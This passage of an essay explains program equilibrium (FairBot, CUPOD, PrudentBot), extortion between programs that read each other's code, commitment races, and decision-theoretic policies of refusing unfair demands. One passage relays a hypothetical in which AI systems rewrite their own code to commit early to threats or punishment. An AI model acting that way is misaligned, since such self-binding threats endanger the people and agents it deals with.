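4. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so the first three steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

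The proof of mutual cooperation is finite and doesn't require tracing one program's search inside the other's. Both FairBots find it and cooperate. There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot's code does nothing with a proof that its opponent defects.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, for example because they are written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". The first program's code guarantees □B → A, and the second's guarantees □A → B. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it would make both true. Löb's theorem, applied to "A and B" as a single statement, then implies that both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can even use different axioms, provided the two systems have enough in common to carry out the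 argument.

The pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains in an appendix. If Y replaces his FairBot with a program that cooperates with X's, he gets at most the 3 he already had. If his new program defects, X's FairBot cannot prove that the new program cooperates, so X's FairBot defects too, and Y gets 1.

### Searches that have to end

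Barasz and colleagues' FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that stop after checking all proofs of at most *k* characters. Two FairBots with this limit cooperate if *k* is large enough. Critch and colleagues call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

The limit affects the result because a program still has to choose a move when its search ends without a proof. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates if the limit is ten characters, because no proof is that short, but finds a proof and defects if the limit is a billion characters.

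Going through every string in alphabetical order would take far too long. But the theorem does not depend on the search order, and if both programs try the proof above first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This does require each programmer to have some idea of what the other program will look like, which is a milder form of the coordination that CliqueBot needs.

The result also doesn't require the programs to be completely predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with at least that probability. For *q* of at least 1/2, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* = 0.95.

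If a cooperative opponent's code is so tangled that FairBot can't find a proof that it will cooperate within the limit, FairBot defects and the opponent gets 0. FairBot is therefore safe for the player who submits it, but not for every cooperative opponent. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

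FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They argue that we should not picture the other side as a trusting person, because many things that nobody feels obliged to repay also count as unconditional cooperators. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, which nobody would repay by infecting friends.

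Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, defects against unconditional cooperators, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot.

The second proof is harder. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof fails. Proving that a search will fail requires ruling out a contradiction in the axioms, since a contradiction would allow a proof of anything. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use a stronger system for this check, which adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom.

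They expected their results to carry over to programs with limited searches, but this is now in doubt for PrudentBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied a version that uses the same limit for both proofs. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on whether certain proofs fit within that limit, and showing that they do would settle an open problem about how long proofs of consistency have to be. It is therefore not known whether the two copies get 3 each or 1 each.

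No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every other program but not with that one. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be the best of its kind and did not find one.

### The program that gives the benefit of the doubt

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of FairBot. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CUPOD looks nicer because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

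Yet two CUPODs defect against each other once their limits are large enough. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both programs find it. Critch and colleagues warn that transparency may likewise end cooperation between organisations that have been cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. They suggest that before such organisations open their inner workings to each other, they adopt a policy like FairBot's and cooperate on evidence that the other side will.

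Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit CUPOD, but they could not prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in either program's rule gives the other's rule, which suggests that the two should make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates alone, so if their moves are opposite, CUPOD must cooperate while FairBot defects. This argument is incomplete because both programs use the same proof checker, which might treat the two moves differently.

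Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system in which the moves are interchangeable. The system represents the moves by two constants, and an axiom requires one constant to be 0 and the other to be 1 without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects against it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though FairBot had proved that CUPOD cooperates. That is impossible, so both fail. FairBot then defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This holds for any search limit, as long as both programs have the same one.

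Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in their full set of results. Lean accepts only valid steps, no matter who wrote them, but readers still have to check that the ten basic definitions describe the game correctly. The proof also applies only to a single proof system, whereas Critch and colleagues had posed the problem for any system that meets certain conditions.

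With large limits and the usual payoffs, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

FairBot does at least as well as CUPOD against each of the four. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including these four, in which programs became more common when they scored above average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the unsolved problem about consistency proofs. When they assumed the opposite answer to that problem, about 96% of populations ended in full cooperation.

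Even specialists find it hard to predict what such programs will do, so a player could read a program's code carefully and still be wrong about its behavior. Critch and colleagues also proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the program found a proof of the statement, it would defect, making "I cooperate" false and the statement true. The statement would therefore be true if it had a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one, and the program defects regardless of its opponent.

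### Programs that simulate each other

Caspar Oesterheld found a way to stop the infinite regress of simulations without using proofs. His 2019 program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies its move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chain of simulations eventually stops with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 runs if ε is 0.05. The last run outputs "cooperate", and each earlier run copies the output of the run it simulated, so both programs cooperate.

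Suppose that Y replaces his program with one that defects against X's with probability *d*. When X's program simulates it, the simulation also defects with probability *d*, since Y's program receives the same input and cannot tell whether the game is real. Y then expects

3 − (1 − 3ε)*d* − (1 − ε)*d*²

which is less than 3 for any *d* above zero, as long as ε is at most 1/3. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. It is not quite as safe as a pair of FairBots, because X's program sometimes cooperates without checking. With ε = 0.05, an unconditional defector averages 1.2 against it and holds it to 0.95. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

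Oesterheld argued that simulating an opponent takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. Critch and colleagues replied that better search methods could make proof search more efficient than simulation. Players may not have to use the same method, a question that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines. If there were a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot would cooperate, and Oesterheld's program would then cooperate either outright or by copying FairBot's move. This implication meets the condition of Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate.

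Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each run has to simulate two opponents, each of which simulates two more. When ε is less than 1/2, the number of simulations may grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, analyses programs for any number of players. These programs also receive a sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. If all the simulations at a given depth use the same random number, they all stop together.

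### Did Press and Dyson formalise superrationality?

The LessWrong contributor who asked this in 2012 was thinking of the treaty between two players who both understand zero-determinant strategies. If X cooperates with probabilities (1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2), her column in the determinant is (0, −0.2, 0.3, 0.2). Each entry is 0.3 minus a tenth of Y's payoff, so Y averages 3 whatever he does. If Y uses the same strategy, X also averages 3. The two payoffs in a round add to 6 only when both players cooperate, so they must cooperate in almost every round.

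Neither player directly gains by keeping the treaty or by breaking it. If Y starts to defect in every round, X cooperates in half the rounds, and Y gets 5 in those and 1 in the others. Y still averages 3, while X's average falls to 0.5.

Y has reason to keep the treaty because X can switch strategy. With (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, she holds him to 2 points a round. The treaty Press described in the Edge exchange on Press and Dyson's paper calls for a penalty equal to the loss, but that is not always possible with these payoffs. X loses 2.5 points a round when Y constantly defects, but she can take at most 2 a round from him because she cannot hold him below 1. To make up for 100 rounds of defection, she would have to punish him for 125.

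Press thought the treaty left more room for diplomacy than tit for tat, which punishes every defection in the next round. A player who suspects a breach can stop to negotiate and still impose the full penalty later. Punishing also doesn't lower her own score if Y has gone back to holding it at 3, since her moves then don't affect it.

The treaty does not formalise superrationality, because it needs later rounds to punish a breach. It also leaves each player indifferent about his own moves, whereas a superrational player believes that defecting would give him a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

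Program equilibrium comes closer to Hofstadter's reasoning, because it produces cooperation in a single round. The closest match is a program described by Critch and colleagues, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", something Hofstadter's players take for granted. Against an exact copy, the two halves of that sentence are identical, so the proof is trivial, just as Hofstadter's argument is easiest to accept for two players who think exactly alike. Against a FairBot, the proof needs Löb's theorem, but both programs still cooperate.

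Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". Real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code, and the computations could take too long to be practical. The results also concern programs that players have already chosen to submit. These programs protect a player from cooperating while the opponent defects, but they do not prevent the opponent from submitting a program written to demand more than an equal share.

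## The claim that readable code lets the first to commit extort the other

Programs that read each other's code can stabilise mutual cooperation, but also an unequal division of the gains, including the one an extortioner gets in the repeated game. The division they reach may then depend on who commits first.

### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

In any two-player game, each player has a lowest payoff that the other can hold him to. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) calls this his threat point. Y's threat point, *v*<sub>Y</sub>, is the smallest of the amounts Y gets by responding as well as he can to each strategy X could use, including random ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both threat points are 1. If X defects, Y gets at most 1, and Y can guarantee himself at least 1 by defecting.

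A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it on average. Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player at least his threat point. This is called a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

To prove it, choose any such pair of payoffs and the strategies that produce it. Let both players submit the same text, with two instructions:

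1. If the other program has the same text as this one, play the chosen strategy for your own role, X or Y.
2. Otherwise, play the strategy that holds the other player to his threat point.

If both submit this text, they get the chosen payoffs. If Y submits anything else, X's program follows the second instruction, and Y gets at most *v*<sub>Y</sub>, which is no more than he gets by submitting the text. The same goes for X, so neither gains by switching.

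No program equilibrium gives a player less than his threat point. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a strategy that guarantees him at least his threat point, whatever the other player does. A player who was getting less would gain by switching to a program that plays this strategy and ignores the other's code.

The programs in the proof respond to each other's text rather than each other's moves, which avoids circular instructions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the danger with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Tennenholtz also allows only programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) extends the idea to programs in general by making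 payoffs depend on how long the programs run.

Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, which in some games rules out attractive divisions of the payoffs. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would earn each player 5 on average, but the best equal payoff they can reach by randomising separately is 3.125. Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem that also covers the coin toss, using a lottery that neither player can bias alone. The distinction doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because separate randomising already reaches every possible average of the four outcomes.

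The theorem leaves the players with too many equilibria, including mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and divisions that give one player almost 4.33 and the other barely more than 1. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not explain how players coordinate on it, as Duclaux and colleagues point out about repeated games.

### An extortionate pair of programs

Suppose that X's program defects with probability 4/11 and Y's program always cooperates, provided that each finds the expected text when it reads the other. If either finds anything else, it defects. The average payoffs are

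X: 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 21/11 + 20/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73

Y: 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 0 = 21/11, or about 1.91

X gains 30/11 over the mutual-defection payoff and Y gains 10/11, so the extortion factor is 3. These are the average gains that Press and Dyson's extortioner and an opponent who always cooperates get in the repeated game.

If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, instead of 1.91 for Y or 3.73 for X. X also can't secretly raise her chance of defecting to 5/11, because that would change her program's text.

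The same construction works for any other extortion factor χ. X's program cooperates with probability (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2), which is 1 for an even split (χ = 1) and falls towards 1/3 as χ grows.

With Tennenholtz's method, the two players can submit identical text, in which one line makes X's copy defect with probability 4/11 and another makes Y's copy cooperate. Two agents can therefore run the same code, know that they do, and still divide the gains three to one. Hofstadter's argument doesn't apply here, because it requires players in the same position, and this code treats the two positions differently.

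Extortion is not an equilibrium in the repeated game. If Y always cooperates, X could get 5 a round by always defecting, so only her own commitment limits her to 3.73. In the program game, Y's program also limits her to that amount, because it defects if she submits a program designed to get her more. So when Y agrees to the unequal split, Y also guarantees that the split gets no worse.

The programs can reach this split without checking for matching text. X's program could cooperate with probability 7/11 if it can prove that Y's always cooperates with it, and otherwise defect. Y's could cooperate if it can prove that X's cooperates with probability at least 7/11, and otherwise defect. A proof of either half of this bargain makes the other half true, so the argument from Löb's theorem that two differently written FairBots cooperate also applies here. X gets 41/11 and Y gets 21/11. *Characterising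 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that programs that simulate each other can enforce fewer of the folk theorem's equilibria, even with two players.

Y's program is unexploitable in one sense, because no opponent can make Y average less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection. But this guarantee doesn't limit how much of the gain above 1 goes to X, so a program that accepts an extortion factor of 3 or 300 can still meet it.

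The guarantee is also only about averages. In 4 games out of 11, Y cooperates while X defects, and he gets 0. FairBot, by contrast, would find no proof that X's program cooperates, since that program sometimes defects, so both players would defect and get 1. With these payoffs, the averages can differ only if one player sometimes cooperates while the other defects, so no program can leave FairBot with the smaller share. But a player who knows that X has submitted the extortionate program gets 1 by submitting FairBot and an average of 1.91 by submitting the program X expects.

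### What the first to commit gains

Now suppose X publishes a program she can't change, and Y reads it before writing his own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to a fixed move would not help her, because Y defects whichever move she commits to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the same point, that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

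She needs a conditional commitment, which makes her program the proposal in an Ultimatum Game. Her program might cooperate with probability 7/11 if Y's program always cooperates, and defect otherwise. Y's best reply is then a program that always cooperates, which earns him 1.91. X can ask for more by raising her probability of defecting against that program to just under 2/3. Y then averages slightly more than 1 by accepting, and she averages almost 4.33. The folk theorem allowed a wide range of divisions, but X can choose the one that suits her best if she commits first and Y gives his best reply.

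Y can refuse to submit any program that responds to X's. Kalai and colleagues require every player to have this option, and the other player's program can then detect only that Y has declined, not which move he will make. But X's program can defect against anyone who declines, which leaves Y with at most 1.

Readable code also removes Y's best reason for holding out in the repeated game, the hope that X will relent. If her code never backs down, he knows he will lose 0.91 a round for as long as he refuses. His theory of mind then helps him no more than it would against an X who had fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

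A player might instead submit a program that reads the opponent's code and plays the best reply to it. In Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, this program gets 5 against a program that always swerves. But against a program that always goes straight, it swerves and gets 1, while its opponent gets 5. So if Y submits the best-reply program, X does best with a program that ignores Y's code and always goes straight. If both players submit best-reply programs, the programs fall into the same infinite regress as two programs that run each other.

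### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's LessWrong post *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when agents on both sides understand this advantage. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

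An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, and it can learn about them by reading code or by working out what the other agent would do. So by "first" he doesn't mean earlier in time. X could commit a year after Y and still come first if Y's decision depends on predicting X's decision and X's doesn't depend on Y's.

This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought things through. An agent that studies its rivals may discover that one has already committed, and its best reply will then be to adapt. It could instead think about bargaining in general without asking what any particular rival has done. But, as with Schelling's unreachable bargainer, ignorance helps only if the rival knows about it before choosing.

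We can work out the size of the incentive by assuming that each player either commits early, without looking at the other, or waits. A player who waits gives the best reply to any commitment he finds, and two players who wait agree on a payoff of 3 each.

| | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma, extortion with χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither commits early** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **Only X commits early** | X gets 5, Y gets 1 | X gets 3.73, Y gets 1.91 |
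| **Both commit early** | 0 each | 1 each |
| **Committing early pays if the chance that the other has done so is below** | 2/3 | 4/9 |

If the other player has committed early with probability *c*, then in Chicken committing early earns 5(1 − *c*) on average and waiting earns 3(1 − *c*) + *c*. Committing early is better when *c* is less than 2/3. If every player commits early two thirds of the time, nobody gains by doing so more or less often. Four ninths of encounters then end in a crash, and the average payoff is 1.67, compared with 3 if everyone waited.

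The Chicken column has the same payoffs as Chicken, with committing early in place of going straight. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma column rank in the same order, though the numbers differ, so the chance to extort turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a form of Chicken. The 4/9 threshold in that column is also the share of extortioners in a population at which extortioners and unconditional cooperators did equally well, because the four payoffs are the same in both cases.

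Larger demands intensify the race to commit first. If both players would demand a factor of 10, a player does better by committing early unless the other is at least 78% likely to have already committed. A player who waits and then accepts such a demand gets only 1.31, so he has little to lose by risking a collision, which would give him 1.

### Does submitting at the same time remove the problem?

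In the formal definition of a program game, players choose their programs at the same time, without seeing each other's. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) likewise has players choose their commitments simultaneously and independently. X therefore can't publish a program and wait for Y to adapt to it.

This reply works against that manoeuvre, but the extortionate pair of programs was already an equilibrium when the players submitted simultaneously. If Y expects X to submit her program from that pair, his best response is to submit the other one. X no longer has to publish her program, but she still has to make Y expect it, for example through a reputation for never settling for less. Y could try to create the opposite expectation, and the folk theorem doesn't imply that either will succeed.

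A shared deadline also doesn't prevent a program from adapting after submission. In Chicken, the best-reply program loses to the one that always goes straight even if both are submitted at the same moment, because only the best-reply program's move depends on its opponent's. Someone also has to enforce the deadline. Otherwise, an agent that can rewrite its own code can commit long before it meets its future opponents, whether or not they are ready.

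### When commitments collide

The table already includes the risk a player takes by committing early, and this risk deters a player only if the other is likely enough to have committed. Kokotajlo regards collisions as the main danger of commitment races. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to continue, which increases their joint winnings, or to stop and take the larger share. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each does better by committing before the others.

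Commitments can collide even when both sides mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain.

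Suppose X and Y have $90 to divide, Y has no use for more than $45, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One rule is to maximize the product of their gains, which gives each of them $45. Another is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the money in proportion to the most each could hope for. That is $90 for X and $45 for Y, so X gets $60 and Y gets $30. If X has committed to the second rule and Y to the first, X claims $60 and Y claims $45, which is $15 more than they have. Each sees the other's claim as an attempt at bullying, and both are committed to punishing it.

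Missing information can have the same effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other country's army is. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong opponent will reject by going to war. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the two countries can avoid war if each can commit to revealing its secrets only to an opponent who has made the matching commitment. As in Tennenholtz's proof, both sides must already have settled on the same arrangement.

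Kokotajlo considers the objection that an intelligent agent would foresee these disasters and make a better commitment. He replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has done the thinking that would make it wise. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among advanced AI systems too. He answers that such systems could bind themselves by changing their code, which people can't do, and that concern for their reputation might restrain them less. He gives no estimate of how often races would occur and describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held".

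The calculations in the table also assume that a player who waits will give in once he learns that the other has committed. If X expects Y to refuse even when refusing lowers his own payoff, committing early gets her 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in Chicken, and she does better by waiting.

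## The claim that refusing unfair demands as a policy removes the threat

The commitment race in the previous section depends on players who give in to any demand already in place. Defenders of functional and updateless decision theory say that such players are making decisions the wrong way. If X chooses her demand by predicting Y's reply, and Y will refuse extortion, X has no reason to try it.

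### How a reply can affect a demand that came before it

Suppose Y has read X's program and found that it demands a split with χ = 3. Y averages 1.91 if he gives in and gets 1 if he refuses. Nothing he does now can change X's program, so if he follows causal decision theory, he gives in. If X foresaw this, X was right to make the demand.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) propose functional decision theory as an alternative. An agent who follows it asks which output of its decision function, the procedure that turns its situation into a choice, would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. If X predicted Y by working through Y's procedure, that procedure has run twice, once in her forecast and once in his reply. Arbital's online dialogue *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* compares this to two pocket calculators,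 one on Earth and one on Mars, which both give 4 for 2 + 2 although no signal passes between them. So Y shouldn't imagine changing his reply while X's forecast stays the same. If his procedure outputs "give in", X has foreseen it and made her demand, and he gets 1.91. If it outputs "refuse", X has foreseen that and settled for mutual cooperation, and he gets 3.

The dialogue also uses Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish man is dying of thirst in the desert, and an equally selfish driver, who is very good at reading faces, offers to take him to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing. A causal decision theorist knows he won't pay, and the driver sees this in his face and leaves him to die. A man whose decision procedure outputs "pay" gets the ride. Refusing an extortioner works the same way, since Y accepts a loss at the end in return for the larger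 benefit of X having predicted earlier that he would.

An updateless agent reaches the same result differently, by choosing a whole policy before it observes anything and keeping to it afterwards. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so the updateless agent pays after heads, even though by then paying just loses it $100. Similarly, before X chooses her demand, a policy of refusing is worth 3 to Y and a policy of giving in is worth 1.91, so an updateless Y refuses even if a demand arrives.

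Refusing can be better for Y even if X's forecasts are imperfect. Suppose they are right with probability *r*, and that she demands χ = 3 whenever she expects Y to give in and otherwise cooperates. Y's expected payoff is then 1 + 2*r* if he refuses and 3 − 12*r*/11 if he gives in, so refusing is better once *r* is above about 65%. At *r* = 90%, he gets 2.80 by refusing and 2.02 by giving in.

A causal decision theorist can often get the same benefit, provided he acts early enough. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that programs read and respond to each other in an ordinary causal way. If X will read Y's program before she settles on a demand, then Y also does best under causal decision theory to submit a program that refuses unfair demands. The theories' recommendations differ only when X predicts Y before he can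 bind himself.

In that case the dispute is about what counts as rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed functional decision theory, says its driving idea is to judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, an agent should expose a blackmailer instead of paying. A critic can agree that it is good to be an agent who refuses and still deny that refusing makes sense once the threat has arrived, because by then Y can no longer choose not to be threatened. Defenders reply that X was predicting what Y would do at exactly that moment, and that she can gain by threatening an agent who would relent then. Whether X gains from her demand depends on what Y will do, regardless of whether philosophers would call it rational.

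### Refusing just often enough

If Y always refuses, he loses 0.91 a round whenever X makes her demand anyway, perhaps because she misread him or because she thinks she deserves more. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a rule under which Y would lose less.

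Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate throughout and get 12 each. But one might insist on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 and the other 9. Accepting would still be better for the victim than the 8 it would get if both always defected. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, since otherwise every agent that knows its code will offer it the same bargain.

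Now suppose the other agent sincerely believes 13 to 11 is fair. Accepting that split would reward agents for having convenient beliefs about fairness. Yudkowsky's agent could accept 11 to 10 instead. Both agents would then get less than they would from the fair split of 12 each, but more than they would from fighting. In general, the agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share.

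A commenter under the post compared this to zero-determinant strategies. The generous ones fit the description closely, because a player who uses one scores below 3 only if the opponent does too. As a generous Y's factor grows against the χ = 3 extortioner, Y's score approaches 1.67 and the extortioner's approaches 3.

The rule in Yudkowsky's post is deterministic, but Arbital describes a later version that involves chance, for an Ultimatum Game over $10. The responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers him $4. He accepts with a probability of 83%, so he still gets $4 most of the time, but the proposer expects $4.98, slightly less than she would have got by offering $5.

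The same calculation works for extortion. If Y accepts X's demand with probability *a* and otherwise defects throughout, X expects 1 + 30*a*/11. This is below the fair score of 3 if *a* is less than 22/30, or about 73%. At that limit, Y expects 1 + (22/30) × (10/11), or 1.67, compared with 1.91 if he always accepted.

| χ | Y accepts less often than | Y expects at that limit | Y gets by giving in |
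|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.40 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 64% | 1.20 | 1.31 |

X is indifferent when Y accepts at exactly the limit, so Y has to accept slightly less often than that. To make X lose more as she demands more, Y has to go further below the limit for larger demands. The limit never falls below 60%, however large χ becomes, so Y can discourage even extreme demands while accepting them more than half the time.

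With χ = 3, Y loses 0.24 a round by following the rule if X demands anyway. But an X who predicts him does better by cooperating, and Y then gets 3. Suppose that, among the players who would extort a compliant Y, some choose their demands by predicting him and the rest demand χ = 3 from everyone. Accepting 73% of the time then earns Y more than giving in if at least 2 in 11 of these players (18%) are predictors. Always refusing does so only if at least 5 in 11 (45%) are.

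Neither decision theory leads to this rule by itself. Arbital's dialogue says that nobody has derived it from first principles and calls it a guess. It also describes a responder who follows the new theory and a causal proposer, who know each other's code. The responder rejects any offer below $9, and the proposer foresees this and hands over nearly all the money. So a policy of refusal can also be used to extort. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Y could refuse everything except a split with χ = 3 in his own favour, and an X who merely predicts and adapts would do best to accept. Y stops at 3 each because of his idea of fairness, which has to come from outside the decision theory.

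### Demands that ignore the reply

Press and Dyson had already identified the main limit on refusal, which is that it achieves nothing against an X who has set a strategy and will no longer change it. Compared with always accepting, over 1,000 rounds against such an X, Y loses an average of 242 points by accepting only 73% of the time and 909 by always refusing.

Some defenders would follow the rule even here. If Y made an exception for opponents whose demands plainly don't depend on him, other players would have a reason to turn themselves into such opponents. An X who commits early to χ = 3 gains nothing against a Y who refuses early and late demands alike. This reply is a good one when X knows before she commits that Y is such a player, but if she doesn't know, Y lowers his own payoff by refusing and doesn't deter her.

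X may also be unable to tell opponents apart. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that refusals have to lower the demander's payoff enough that a few compliant agents don't make unfair demands worthwhile. If a fifth of the population always gives in to χ = 3, the others can accept at most 67% of the time without raising X's average above 3. If half give in, the others can accept only 47% of the time, and each of them averages 1.42 when X extorts him. Once more than 73% give in, X profits from extortion even if everyone else always refuses, so a player who refuses lowers his own payoff without deterring X.

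How much Y loses by following the rule also depends on the threat. Let *G* be what X gains over the fair outcome if Y accepts, and *L* what she loses if he refuses. X does worse on average by making the demand if Y accepts with a probability below *L*/(*G* + *L*). With χ = 3, *G* is 0.73 and *L* is 2, so the threshold is again 73%. If X lost only 0.1 when Y refused, he would have to refuse 88% of the time and take a loss each time. If she lost nothing, he would always have to refuse.

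*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three conditions under which extortion works well: the threatener can gain much more than she can lose, the victim has little to gain or lose relative to giving in, and the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener. X's demand for χ = 3 does badly on all three. Compared with mutual cooperation, she stands to gain 0.73 and lose 2. Compared with giving in, Y gains 1.09 if he gets a fair split and loses 0.91 if he doesn't. Mutual defection hurts them both equally. The worked example is therefore an easy case for the policy of refusing, and a threat that X could carry out with little loss to herself would be a much harder one.

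### Who decides what is fair

The rule requires Y to know what a fair split is, and Yudkowsky's post assumes that he does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game's symmetry suggests 3 each. A fair split is harder to identify in other games, partly because a player's payoffs measure only how that player ranks outcomes and the gambles over them. If we doubled all of Y's payoffs, he would make the same choices, but a demand with an extortion factor of 3 would have a factor of 1.5. We therefore have to decide how to compare one player's points with the other's before we can say whether their gains are equal.

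Two agents may disagree about what is fair. In the previous section's dispute over $90, X thought a fair split was $60 for her and $30 for Y, while Y thought it was $45 each, and both ended up with nothing. If Y uses the rule, he accepts X's proposal with a probability slightly below 45/60, or three quarters. X then expects just under $45 and Y just under $22.50. This is much better than nothing, but they still lose the whole $90 in about a quarter of such disputes.

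A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a way to avoid the gamble by giving each side what the other considers its fair share. X would get $45, Y would get $30, and $15 would go to waste. Compared with the random rule, Y does better and X does no worse. However, X's payoff no longer depends on how much she thinks Y should have, so she could say that he deserves $5, out of spite or as a bargaining tactic, and lose nothing. Another commenter therefore wanted to keep at least a small penalty for unfair proposals. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

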